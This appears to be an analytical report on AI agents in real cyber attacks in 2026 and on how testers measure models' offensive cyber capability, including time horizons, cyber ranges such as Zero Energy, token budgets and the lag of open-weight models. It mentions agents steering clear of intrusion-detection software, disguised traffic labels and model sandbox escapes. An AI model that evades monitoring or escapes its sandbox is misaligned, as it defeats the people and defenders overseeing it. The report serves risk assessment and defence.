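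There may also be exceptions to CISA's finding that only speed and scale have changed. Greig cites an Amazon report that Chinese hackers allegedly used Cairn, one of these frameworks, to discover a previously unknown flaw while breaking into several Asian universities. Italy's agency also says that the frameworks give inexperienced attackers a reach that used to require skill. This is compatible with CISA's finding, because these attackers could be using existing techniques that they couldn't carry out before.

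### How investigators infer that an agent was involved

A victim's network records show that somebody logged in and copied a file, but not whether a person or a language model decided to do it. Investigators have to infer which it was, and each of their methods misses some attacks.

An AI company can read the requests that attackers send to its models, and these requests are direct evidence that the attackers used AI. Anthropic's study of banned users covers 832 accounts, which the company found through automated safeguards and its own investigations. Such records leave out attackers who avoided detection or used another developer's model. Anthropic's sample also ends in March 2026, four months before ARTEX appeared. And a request to attack a company doesn't prove that the attack worked.

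Servers that attackers leave exposed can hold their AI agents' instructions and session records, as in both of the ARTEX campaigns that CrowdStrike investigated. Investigators can use these records to see in detail how an agent worked, but not to estimate what share of all attackers use agents, because the records overrepresent careless attackers.

Looking for behaviour that seems too fast or too adaptive for a person is the method that can cover the most attacks. Meyers said that in the case of a group called Vault Panda, an agent sent 1,100 commands in 58 minutes while CrowdStrike watched it "learn in real time". The FBI lists quick decisions, rapid changes to requests that fail, and the use of newly found passwords as typical signs. Speed is weak evidence on its own, since an ordinary scanner can be just as fast. An intruder who found a password in an administrator's notes and tried it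 elsewhere within seconds would look more like an agent, though a script can do that too if the password is in a predictable format.

A reported total can be nearly right even when many of the cases in it are misclassified. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 intrusions, agents carry out 100. Investigators recognise 60 of those and wrongly attribute 45 of the other 900 (5%) to agents. They report 105 attacks by agents, which is close to the true number, but people or ordinary scripts carried out 45 of them. Anyone who used the 105 cases to study who uses agents, or how much damage agents do, could be badly misled.

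Labels in the traffic help only a little in identifying attacks. Some ARTEX traffic contains the word "artex", but the FBI warns that attackers may change the label to something reassuring, such as "security-scan". Legitimate testers use the same software, so even a genuine label doesn't prove a crime.

Attackers can also avoid the places where investigators look. Trent points out that Vapor Panda's agents deliberately stayed away from machines with software that detects intrusions. Security companies rely heavily on such software, so their counts may be too low. An agent slowed to a human pace would be even harder to recognise. No one can say whether missed cases outnumber the scripts that investigators mistake for agents.

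### From attempts to damage

In the dental example, a rejected password is an attempt, taking control of the booking server is a break-in, and stealing patients' records is damage. One night of attacks could produce a thousand attempts, one break-in and forty affected clinics, and any of those numbers could appear in a headline.

The ARTEX campaigns show that attempted attacks can far outnumber those known to succeed. Storm-0940 made more than 151,000 failed attempts to guess passwords and never broke in, while CrowdStrike confirmed further activity inside only nine of Vapor Panda's targets. The damage is much clearer in South Korea, where the attacker stole bank customers' data.

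Official notices are often vague about how many attacks succeeded and what harm they did. CISA's "incidents" could be anything from a blocked attempt to a major theft, although the agency probably wasn't called in for every minor attempt. The FBI describes campaigns "targeting" organisations without saying how many succeeded. The NCSC is more precise. It reported that some attacks caused downtime and that others gave intruders a foothold for further work by agents or people, according to *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026).

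Attackers also do harm by using up the time of the people who help victims. Kurtz said companies without an existing contract now have to wait for incident responders. That delay can make any intrusion worse, including one in which the attacker used no AI.

### Which large incidents involved AI agents?

Investigators have published technical evidence that attackers used agents in the South Korean bank thefts, the attack on ConnectWise's customers and Vapor Panda's espionage. Amazon has published similar evidence about the Asian universities. Greig reports that Google saw attackers use Cairn against US aerospace companies.

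Several other cases depend on official statements or press reports. Kobie (2026) reports in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients* that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said a November attack on the Department for Work and Pensions used AI, and that the Canadian government said AI attacks had hit its systems. Martin writes that ARTEX was reportedly behind an October break-in at the European Commission. Otto says that breaches at the CIA, the US Treasury and the College Board, which runs university entrance exams, "have all been linked" to agentic frameworks, but he doesn't set out the evidence. These governments may well have good grounds for their claims that they can't publish, but for now outsiders know less about these cases than about the South Korean thefts.

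The connection is weaker still for many other US breaches. Greig notes that the departments of Defense, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, the federal courts and the FBI all disclosed breaches in the weeks around CISA's alert. CISA's statement makes it likely that agents were involved in some breaches at civilian agencies, but doesn't identify which ones. Timing alone is weak evidence of a connection, since large organisations regularly suffered breaches before AI agents existed.

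The most expensive case, in which hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October, is one of the least certain. Claims Journal mentions the theft in a passage about breaches "attributed to AI tools", but gives no evidence that these thieves used any. An estimate of the money lost to AI agents this autumn would depend almost entirely on whether it included Binance.

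In another October disruption, European governments took websites offline on the 21st after researchers had used AI to find old flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. AI was not the attacker in this case.

The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that November's outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency were linked, or that criminals or other hostile actors had caused them, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). Many people had suspected an attack because the failures came so close together. Microsoft partly blamed a failure during a server upgrade, as Grantham-Philips and colleagues reported on 19 November. The CIA breach that month was a cyberattack, and the Agriculture Department also reported a cyber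 incident, but neither shows that the other failures were attacks. AI may still have contributed indirectly to some outages, because organisations are hurrying to repair flaws that AI tools have found, and a rushed repair can break a system.

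## How are models tested for the ability to attack, and what do the tests show?

Testers pick the model, build the target and record every command, so they know what the model did, how long it took and what it cost, whereas investigators of a real intrusion have to work out afterwards whether an agent was involved. But testers design the target themselves, and it may not represent a real one well.

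### From puzzles to whole networks

The simplest tests are puzzles that need a single skill. For the dental chain, testers might copy only the booking website, add one flaw and hide a code word behind it. A model that reports the code word passes. AISI's puzzles cover skills such as attacking websites and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without seeing its source code). Puzzles are cheap to run and simple to mark, but they are easier than real work because the solver knows that a flaw exists and never has to decide where to go next.

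The best models have solved many of these tests. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, every leading model had fully solved AISI's basic puzzles by February 2026. On the puzzles AISI rates as "Expert", GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% that spring and Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used public test.

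Other tests give the model a known flaw and ask for a working attack. Testers might give the model the dental chain's outdated booking software and a description of its flaw, and the model would have to write a program that uses the flaw to take control of the server. The Zhuhai agent skipped this step by downloading someone else's attack code. One such test is ExploitBench, which the UK and US governments' AI testers used on a Chinese model in July (NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). GPT-6 Astra has since scored 100% on it, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

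Finding a flaw that nobody knows about is usually harder. FrontierCyber, which the company Irregular uses to test for this, is a set of 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware. Each challenge gives the model a goal that testers can check, such as changing a text message on a phone without permission. Nobody plants a flaw for the model to find. Some challenges can be solved with a known flaw, while others need a new one. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

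Irregular sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, but the predictions did not match the results well. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones. Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%, respectively. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges, so a more capable model could still score higher, but the uneven scores at the lower levels make it hard to tell how close either model is to solving an Elite challenge.

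Irregular concluded that Astra couldn't successfully attack fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's own tests, in which Astra successfully attacked a hardened browser and operating system. The two companies may have used different targets, or OpenAI may have been better at getting its model to perform at its best.

These tests don't require an agent to cross a network, but cyber ranges do. In a copy of the dental chain's network, testers would count how many steps the agent completed toward the records database. The agent would have to find each password, work out what it opens, and try something else when it opens nothing. Irregular's CyScenarioBench tests the same kind of persistence with ten long scenarios. Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios.

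### How to measure a time horizon

Comparing a score of 59% on one test with 71% on another isn't useful, because the tasks differ. Time horizons put tests on a common scale by measuring how long their tasks take a human expert. METR, a research non-profit, developed the method for software tasks, and others have since applied it to cyber attacks.

Testers begin by timing experts on a set of tasks. They then give the same tasks to a model, usually several times each, and plot its success rate against the experts' times. Success tends to fall as tasks get longer, so the testers fit a smooth curve to the results. A common choice is a logistic curve on a logarithmic time scale:

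P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

P(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that an expert finishes in time t, and k sets how steeply that chance falls as t increases. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

Suppose experts need 15 minutes for each of ten tasks, one hour for each of another ten, and four hours for each of the last ten. A model completes eight of the 15-minute tasks, five of the one-hour tasks and two of the four-hour tasks. A curve with h = 60 minutes and k = 1 fits these results exactly, because it gives success rates of 80% at 15 minutes, 50% at one hour and 20% at four hours. The model's 50% horizon is therefore one hour, and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. In general, the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/k), so the two horizons are closer together when the curve is steeper.

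The hour in this example is the expert's time. The model itself might finish the task in five minutes or need a whole day.

Testers estimate the doubling time by comparing the best models at different dates. If the best 50% horizon rises from one hour to four hours in ten months, it has doubled twice, so the doubling time is five months. With more models, testers fit an exponential curve to all the horizons.

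The method stops working when a model solves every task. If the later model solved all thirty tasks, the curve would never fall, and any very large value of h would fit the results. Researchers who measure cyber time horizons have already run into this problem.

### How fast the horizon has grown

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, explains the method and reports that two newer models had already exceeded both trends.

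AISI used its puzzles for this rather than its ranges because it had far more puzzles. It timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens and gave the models only a simple scaffold. The results therefore understate what the models can do, but without the token limit the models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon.

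The February estimate didn't depend much on any single model. When AISI left out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. A bigger weakness was the shortage of long tasks. Only six tasks took experts eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded what the test could measure. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. At one doubling every 4.7 months, the horizon would take about 23 months to grow from 16 minutes to eight hours. By May 2026, eight months after Sonnet 4.5's release, Mythos Preview was completing all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. This comparison is rough because it rests on only six tasks and Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the strongest model of its time. AISI said it was unclear whether the two newer models were a one-off break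 from the trend or the start of a faster one.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, got similar figures from a separate set of 291 tasks and tests with ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus estimates a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. The table also shows how much the horizon would grow in a year at each rate.

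| Estimate | Tasks | Models since | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | Unstated | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | Late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus Research, long run | Cyber | 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research, recent | Cyber | 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI's calculation from METR's results, May 2026 | Software engineering | Late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

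Lyptus's headline horizons use a 50% success rate and AISI's use 80%, so their lengths aren't directly comparable. Their doubling times can be compared if success rates fall about as steeply with task length from one model to the next. AISI's November estimate supports this assumption, since the doubling time was eight months at both success rates.

The token budget has a large effect on the length of tasks a model can complete. GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with ten million. At the recent rate of progress measured by Lyptus, the best models would need about ten months to improve by that much, but an attacker can get the same improvement today by paying for more tokens.

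Meserole, who heads a non-profit backed by six large technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, told Congress in June that the newest models followed a long-standing trend and should have surprised nobody. One of his main examples is SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best score would reach 87% by early 2026. The leading models scored about 80% at the start of the year, and Mythos Preview then scored 93%, which Meserole considers only slightly above the forecast.

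But a small difference between scores near the top of a test can reflect a large improvement. A model that scores 93% fails 7% of the tasks, little more than half the 13% that the forecast implied. The evidence supports Meserole better on software in general. METR's doubling time for software tasks falls only from 4.2 months to 4.0 when AISI adds Mythos Preview to the calculation. Both accounts could be right if the spring models improved steadily at software engineering and faster at cyber attacks.

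Neither METR nor AISI could have settled the matter with the tasks they had in the spring. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR judged the improvement roughly on trend but couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities without harder tasks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that by December AISI had repeatedly raised its forecasts during the year and saw no evidence that the acceleration was slowing.

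### The ranges from 2024 to spring 2026

Ranges show progress that puzzles don't, because an agent has to carry out a long plan. AISI's first two ranges are small, undefended networks in which the attacker already has a foothold. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company. "Cooling Tower" simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs a factory or power plant.

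AISI's study of these ranges, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With ten million tokens per attempt, GPT-4o, the oldest, completed an average of 1.7 steps on the company network, while Claude Opus 4.6, one of the newest, averaged 9.8.

The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps. AISI estimated that those steps would take an expert about six of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack. The completed steps therefore averaged about 16 minutes of expert time each, while the remaining ten averaged about 48, so the step count made the model look closer to finishing than it was.

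The industrial range was much harder. The newest models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of its seven steps, and no run completed more than three.

AISI also found that models did better when it gave them more tokens. Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same amount of progress, and AISI saw no sign of a limit. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. This took more money but no extra technical skill from the person running the model.

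According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, AISI paid only about $85 for a 100-million-token attempt with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who can't afford the best model could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts only help if the cheaper model sometimes succeeds, but this fits CrowdStrike's conclusion that token budgets are what hold real attackers back.

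These results were out of date within three months. By May, an updated version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed the company network, "The Last Ones", in six of ten attempts and the industrial range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, that isn't clearly worse than six. The earlier version of Mythos Preview had never completed "Cooling Tower", so an update to an existing model was enough to change AISI's assessment of what the best models could do.

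Open-weight models compared better with closed models on puzzles than on ranges. In July, AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on puzzles, but on the ranges it performed only about as well as Opus 4.5, which is three months older. Testing only with puzzles would have made open-weight models look slightly closer to the best closed ones.

### Zero Energy and the autumn models

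After the spring results, AISI built harder ranges. It worked with the security firm SpecterOps on the hardest, Zero Energy, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research and follows many standard defensive practices. The range has no planted way in.

Constantin gives the results for three OpenAI models, which the table combines with details from Thesis9.

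| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released or announced | July 2026 | September 2026 | November 2026 |
| Successful runs | None | 11 of 11 that finished | 12 of 12 |
| Median time to succeed | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models cost roughly $10 to $11 per hour to run, so GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner.

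Twelve successes in twelve attempts don't prove that a model always succeeds, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a one-in-twenty chance of the same result. But the change from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is far too large to be luck. Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, even though it could nearly complete "The Last Ones". AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

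The Astra models formed theories about the network, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI found this especially striking and had not seen it in its ranges before. Human security researchers work this way when known techniques fail.

A set-up mistake made the range easier than AISI intended, because the models began with more access to internal systems than planned, though without any login details. AISI says they were effectively like an attacker who already had a foothold. The result is therefore better evidence of what the models can do inside a network than of whether they can get into one, and AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version. No security team watched the network or responded to the attack.

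On 1 December, AISI had Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models and said it expected to test other companies' models too. A week later, it published *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI released in November, did about as well as Anthropic's closed model from June on three new ranges with stronger security. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range, presumably Zero Energy.

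Developers also publish their own results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models "Critical" for cyber ability in its card of 17 November, according to Thesis9. AISI said its Zero Energy results support that rating.

Anthropic releases each of its strongest models in two versions. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cyber safeguards and Mythos is for approved organisations (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Testing Mythos therefore comes closer to measuring the model's full ability. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the November model, Mythos 5.2, is better at finding flaws than its predecessor.

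Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, from 1 September, names more of the tests. Mythos 5.1 matched or beat Mythos 5 across the company's internal cyber tests, and substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all the tests in the card, including ExploitBench. Comparisons like these show that a company's models are improving, but not which company's model is the strongest attacker. ExploitBench can't show which of the newest models is strongest either, because one of them now has a perfect score.

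### An open test from Fudan University

Outsiders can't rerun AISI's ranges because the institute doesn't release them. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is an alternative that anyone can download. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai published it in June with the software needed to run it and check the results.

In the first part of the test, an agent attacks 15 real web applications that contain a total of 110 flaws, some previously unknown. It has to find hidden pages as well as the flaws in them. The second part starts after a break-in and covers eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines. Some of these networks include antivirus software or honeypots, which are decoy systems that reveal an intruder.

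Liu and colleagues compared six combinations of model and scaffold, giving each the same prompts and budget. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold did best, solving 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the tasks inside networks. With more specific hints, it solved 33.0% and 46.3%.

For the web tasks, the hints tell the agent which pages have flaws and, at the most generous level, what type of flaw each page has. Even with that help, GPT-5.5 failed on two-thirds of the tasks. Finding the flaws was a large part of the difficulty, but GPT-5.5 often could not turn a flaw into a working attack even when told where it was.

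The agents also could not reliably repeat their successes, triggered honeypots and lost track during attacks with many steps. But they found real flaws that the researchers had not known about, including one in ComfyUI, a popular image-generation program, and sometimes changed their attacks to get past a machine's defences.

GPT-5.5's score of only 31.7% on AgentCyberRange is consistent with its having completed AISI's range, "The Last Ones", in three of ten attempts, because the test conditions differed. AISI's range was a single undefended network, and AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. AgentCyberRange has more varied networks, some of them defended, and limits agents to a fixed number of steps. It is probably the better guide to how reliably the models of early summer could attack an unfamiliar network in a limited number of steps. Its published scores predate GPT-6 Astra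 and the other autumn models.

### Tests that the best models have exhausted

Once a model gets a perfect score on a test, the test can't show how much better the next model is. Meserole warned in June that models were close to perfect scores on many public cyber tests. The table gives the best published results for the main tests in this section.

| Test | What it measures | Best result | Model and date |
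|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's basic puzzles | Single skills | 100% | All leading models, by February 2026 |
| CyBench | Single skills | Every task | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
| ExploitBench | Attacks on known flaws | 100% | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| Zero Energy | A long attack on a hardened network | 12 of 12 runs | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |
| CyScenarioBench | Long attacks | 59% on average | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
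| FrontierCyber | Attacks on real products | 86 of 226 challenges, none of them Elite | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| AgentCyberRange | Attacks inside networks, without hints | 31.7% | GPT-5.5, June 2026 |

The first four tests can no longer rank the leading models, but they can still show whether a weaker or cheaper model has caught up, which is useful for tracking open-weight models. On Zero Energy, one OpenAI model never succeeded and the next one tested succeeded every time, so the test never measured anything in between. A harder range would have the same problem if testers recorded only success or failure. Counting steps, as AISI did on "The Last Ones", shows earlier that a model is getting close to success.

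Irregular's short, single-skill tasks also leave little room for higher scores, except on evasion (avoiding detection). GPT-6 Astra succeeded on every attempt at the network attack tasks and at the tasks that involved finding and exploiting flaws. Despite its large gains elsewhere, it scored 52% on evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. This lack of progress on evasion fits the NCSC's description of attackers' frameworks as noisy.

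## How quickly does a test result go out of date?

AISI's estimates of how quickly the best models' time horizon doubles, first 8 months and then 4.7, each give a rough shelf life for a test result. If the horizon doubles every D months, then in the t months after a test it grows by a factor of

2^(t/D)

In six months, the length of task the best model can handle grows by a factor of about 1.7 at the slower rate and about 2.4 at the faster one. If a test in January found that the best model could handle one-hour tasks, the best model in July would handle tasks of about 1 hour 40 minutes or 2 hours 25 minutes, depending on which rate is right.

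The formula also shows how soon to test again. Testers who can accept an understatement by a factor of k, but no more, set 2^(t/D) equal to k and solve for t:

t = D × log2(k)

The table applies this to AISI's two estimates and to the one from Lyptus Research that The Decoder reported.

| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Retest within, for k = 1.5 | Retest within, for k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
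| 8 months | 1.7 times | 4.7 months | 8 months |
| 5.7 months | 2.1 times | 3.3 months | 5.7 months |
| 4.7 months | 2.4 times | 2.7 months | 4.7 months |

These limits run from the day of the test, not the day of publication. AISI published its Zero Energy results 18 days after the test. With a similar delay, a limit of 2.7 months leaves a little over two months between publishing one result and running the next test.

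### Where the formula breaks down

The doubling time is itself a test result and can go out of date. In November 2025, a tester using AISI's 8-month figure and k = 1.5 would have planned to retest after 4.7 months. If the true doubling time was 4.7 months, the horizon would have doubled by then, and the old result would have been out by a factor of 2 instead of 1.5.

The formula also assumes smooth growth, but models are released one at a time. Two months of growth at the faster rate would lengthen the horizon by about a third. Yet in the two months between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's models went from never breaking into Zero Energy to doing so reliably.

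A steady improvement can produce a jump like this when a test has many steps. Suppose an attack has 30 steps and a failure at any of them ends it. An agent that fails 10% of the time at each step completes only 4% of its attacks. If its failure rate falls to 1%, it completes 74%. Real agents can retry a failed step, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why a model that never completes a range may be closer to doing so than its score suggests. Retesting whenever a developer releases or updates a model is therefore safer than retesting on a fixed schedule.

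More frequent testing doesn't help once a model can solve every task in a test. The pace of testing then depends on how quickly testers can build harder tasks, and AISI took five months to build Zero Energy.

The time horizon measures the length of tasks, so doubling it doesn't necessarily double the damage. The dental chain hadn't fixed an old flaw and had left a password in a maintenance file, so a much better model might add little to what attackers could already do there. Against a well-defended bank, better models might make little difference for a year and then a large difference within a month.

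### Why a result for the same model also ages

People can learn to get more out of a model without changing it. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million per task increased one recent model's 80% horizon from about 40 minutes to about four hours. For the best models, it rose from roughly two hours to 14. If this horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it would take about a year for new models to bring as large an improvement.

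The larger budget is cheap. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Until late 2025, models got stuck early and would have wasted most of the extra tokens. AISI and Irregular found that newer models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed.

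A fixed token budget misses more of each new generation's ability because it cuts off the longest tasks first. An agent needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. AISI found that over the past year, the growth trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If the same ratio applies to the 4.7-month estimate, the doubling time falls to 2.9 months and the retest limit for k = 1.5 to 1.7 months.

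The choice of budget matters even more for forecasts. Suppose a government wants to know when models will reach a horizon of 16 hours, or two working days. If their horizon under one budget is two hours and doubles every 4.7 months, they will need three doublings, or 14 months. If the same models have a horizon of 14 hours under another budget, and it doubles every 2.9 months, they will need less than three weeks.

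AISI's remedy is to publish a model's scores at a range of budgets instead of a single score. These results should stay useful for longer, because a later reader can look up the score for whatever budget attackers can afford by then.

They would still miss improvements in scaffolds. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) describes an experiment in which an assisted set-up found all nine software flaws, while an autonomous one found none. The assisted set-up took months of expert design, which most attackers couldn't manage. But the paper argues that a scaffold becomes a commodity once somebody publishes it, and ARTEX is a good example. A June 2026 result for a DeepSeek model in a simple scaffold would have been a poor guide to what the same model could do inside ARTEX in September.

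### How far behind are open-weight models?

An attacker who relies on open-weight models has to wait until one catches up with the best closed models. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the wait at four to seven months. The wait had been six to ten months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

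The July study tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 puzzles, which ranged from tasks for a technically minded beginner to tasks for someone with ten years' experience in security. It then looked for a closed model with a similar score and compared the release dates. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 matched closed models that were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one that was five months older.

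The upper end of the four-to-seven-month range comes from "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated company network, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best closed models for cyber attacks even when it was new. So the range describes the best open-weight model, and others can be further behind. The FBI found that attackers using ARTEX mostly chose DeepSeek's cheaper Flash models, which AISI didn't test in this study.

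AISI also made little effort to draw out the open-weight models' full capabilities, so the true gap may be slightly shorter. Safeguards would not lengthen the gap much. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping agents develop exploits.

Other estimates give a wider range. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI's role in finding and fixing software flaws, found a lag of about eight months between open and closed models on twelve security tests. It also reports CAISI's estimate that GLM-5.3, released in August, was about four months behind the best US models.

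The newest estimate dates from 8 December, when AISI concluded from its comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with June's Claude Mythos 5 that the gap had "broadly held". *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) gives some of the scores. On a small company network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. These differences are too small to show which model is better, but the scores support AISI's conclusion that the two are comparable.

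| Source | Open-weight models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Released January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months on puzzles, almost 7 on a range |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months on puzzles, more than 7 on a range |
| CAISI, cited by Lbath and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Lbath and colleagues, November 2026 | Best models since 2024 | About 8 months (5.4–10.0) |
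| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 months to its release, 5 to its open weights |

Individual models can fall well outside this pattern. AISI and CAISI tested the earlier Kimi K3 in July and found it "significantly below" the newest closed models, according to NIST. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models.

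Open-weight models can trail the best closed models by fewer months without being closer in ability. When the horizon doubled every eight months, a lag of six to ten months meant that the best closed models could handle tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as open-weight models could. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. The comparison is rough, because the two doubling times probably cover overlapping periods, but it suggests that open-weight models have kept pace with faster progress without getting much closer.

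### How much warning does a test give?

AISI calls the gap a preparation time for defenders. They can use only the part that remains after testers have published their results:

warning time = gap − time from the closed model's release to the published result

The table works this out for gaps of four and seven months, using the speed of some real tests.

| Speed of testing | Release to published result | Warning with a 4-month gap | Warning with a 7-month gap |
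|---|---|---|---|
| As fast as the Kimi K3 assessment | 1 week | 3.8 months | 6.8 months |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | 2 weeks | 3.5 months | 6.5 months |
| GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy | 2–3 months | 1–2 months | 4–5 months |
| Testers first have to build a range like Zero Energy | 5.7 months | None | 1.3 months |

The GPT-6 Astra row matters more than the GPT-6.2 Astra row, because GPT-6 Astra, released in September, could already break into Zero Energy. If the usual gap holds, an open-weight model should match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027, one to five months after AISI published the result. OpenAI had announced in September that the model met its "Critical" threshold, so anyone who acted on the company's own tests had more time before then.

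Even a few months may be too little time for defenders to update their software. Lbath and colleagues cite research showing that an update for ordinary office software can take more than six months to reach 90% of a large organisation's machines. The dental chain had left its booking system unrepaired for two months and had not treated the repair as urgent.

The warning time is also only an estimate of when a capable model becomes available, not of when attacks begin. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes three periods: the lag between release dates, the time a particular attacker needs to find a substitute, and the time until anyone carries out an attack. Criminals with stolen access to a closed model needn't wait for an open one, although they still face the closed model's safeguards. Others may take months to adopt a new model, or may never adopt it if a cheaper one is good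 enough. With ARTEX, the first known misuse came only weeks after release.

### Did the Five Eyes forecast come true?

On 22 June 2026, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) published *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They expected the most advanced AI models to transform both attack and defence, and wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months." They also warned that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated in months, which fits the shelf lives calculated above.

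Many people saw a more alarming version of the forecast. The USSC, a research centre at the University of Sydney, said the agencies had warned that models capable of "devastating new cyber attacks" were months away, but the word "devastating" doesn't appear in the agencies' statement. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) was closer to the statement, describing a warning that AI would dramatically accelerate cyber threats.

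The statement has held up well as a forecast of what models can do. GPT-6 Astra, the first model to break into Zero Energy, arrived within about three months. But it was a fairly safe forecast. Two months before the agencies made it, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had already made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever measured. The agencies also gave no deadline beyond "months", so they could have claimed success at almost any time in the following year or more.

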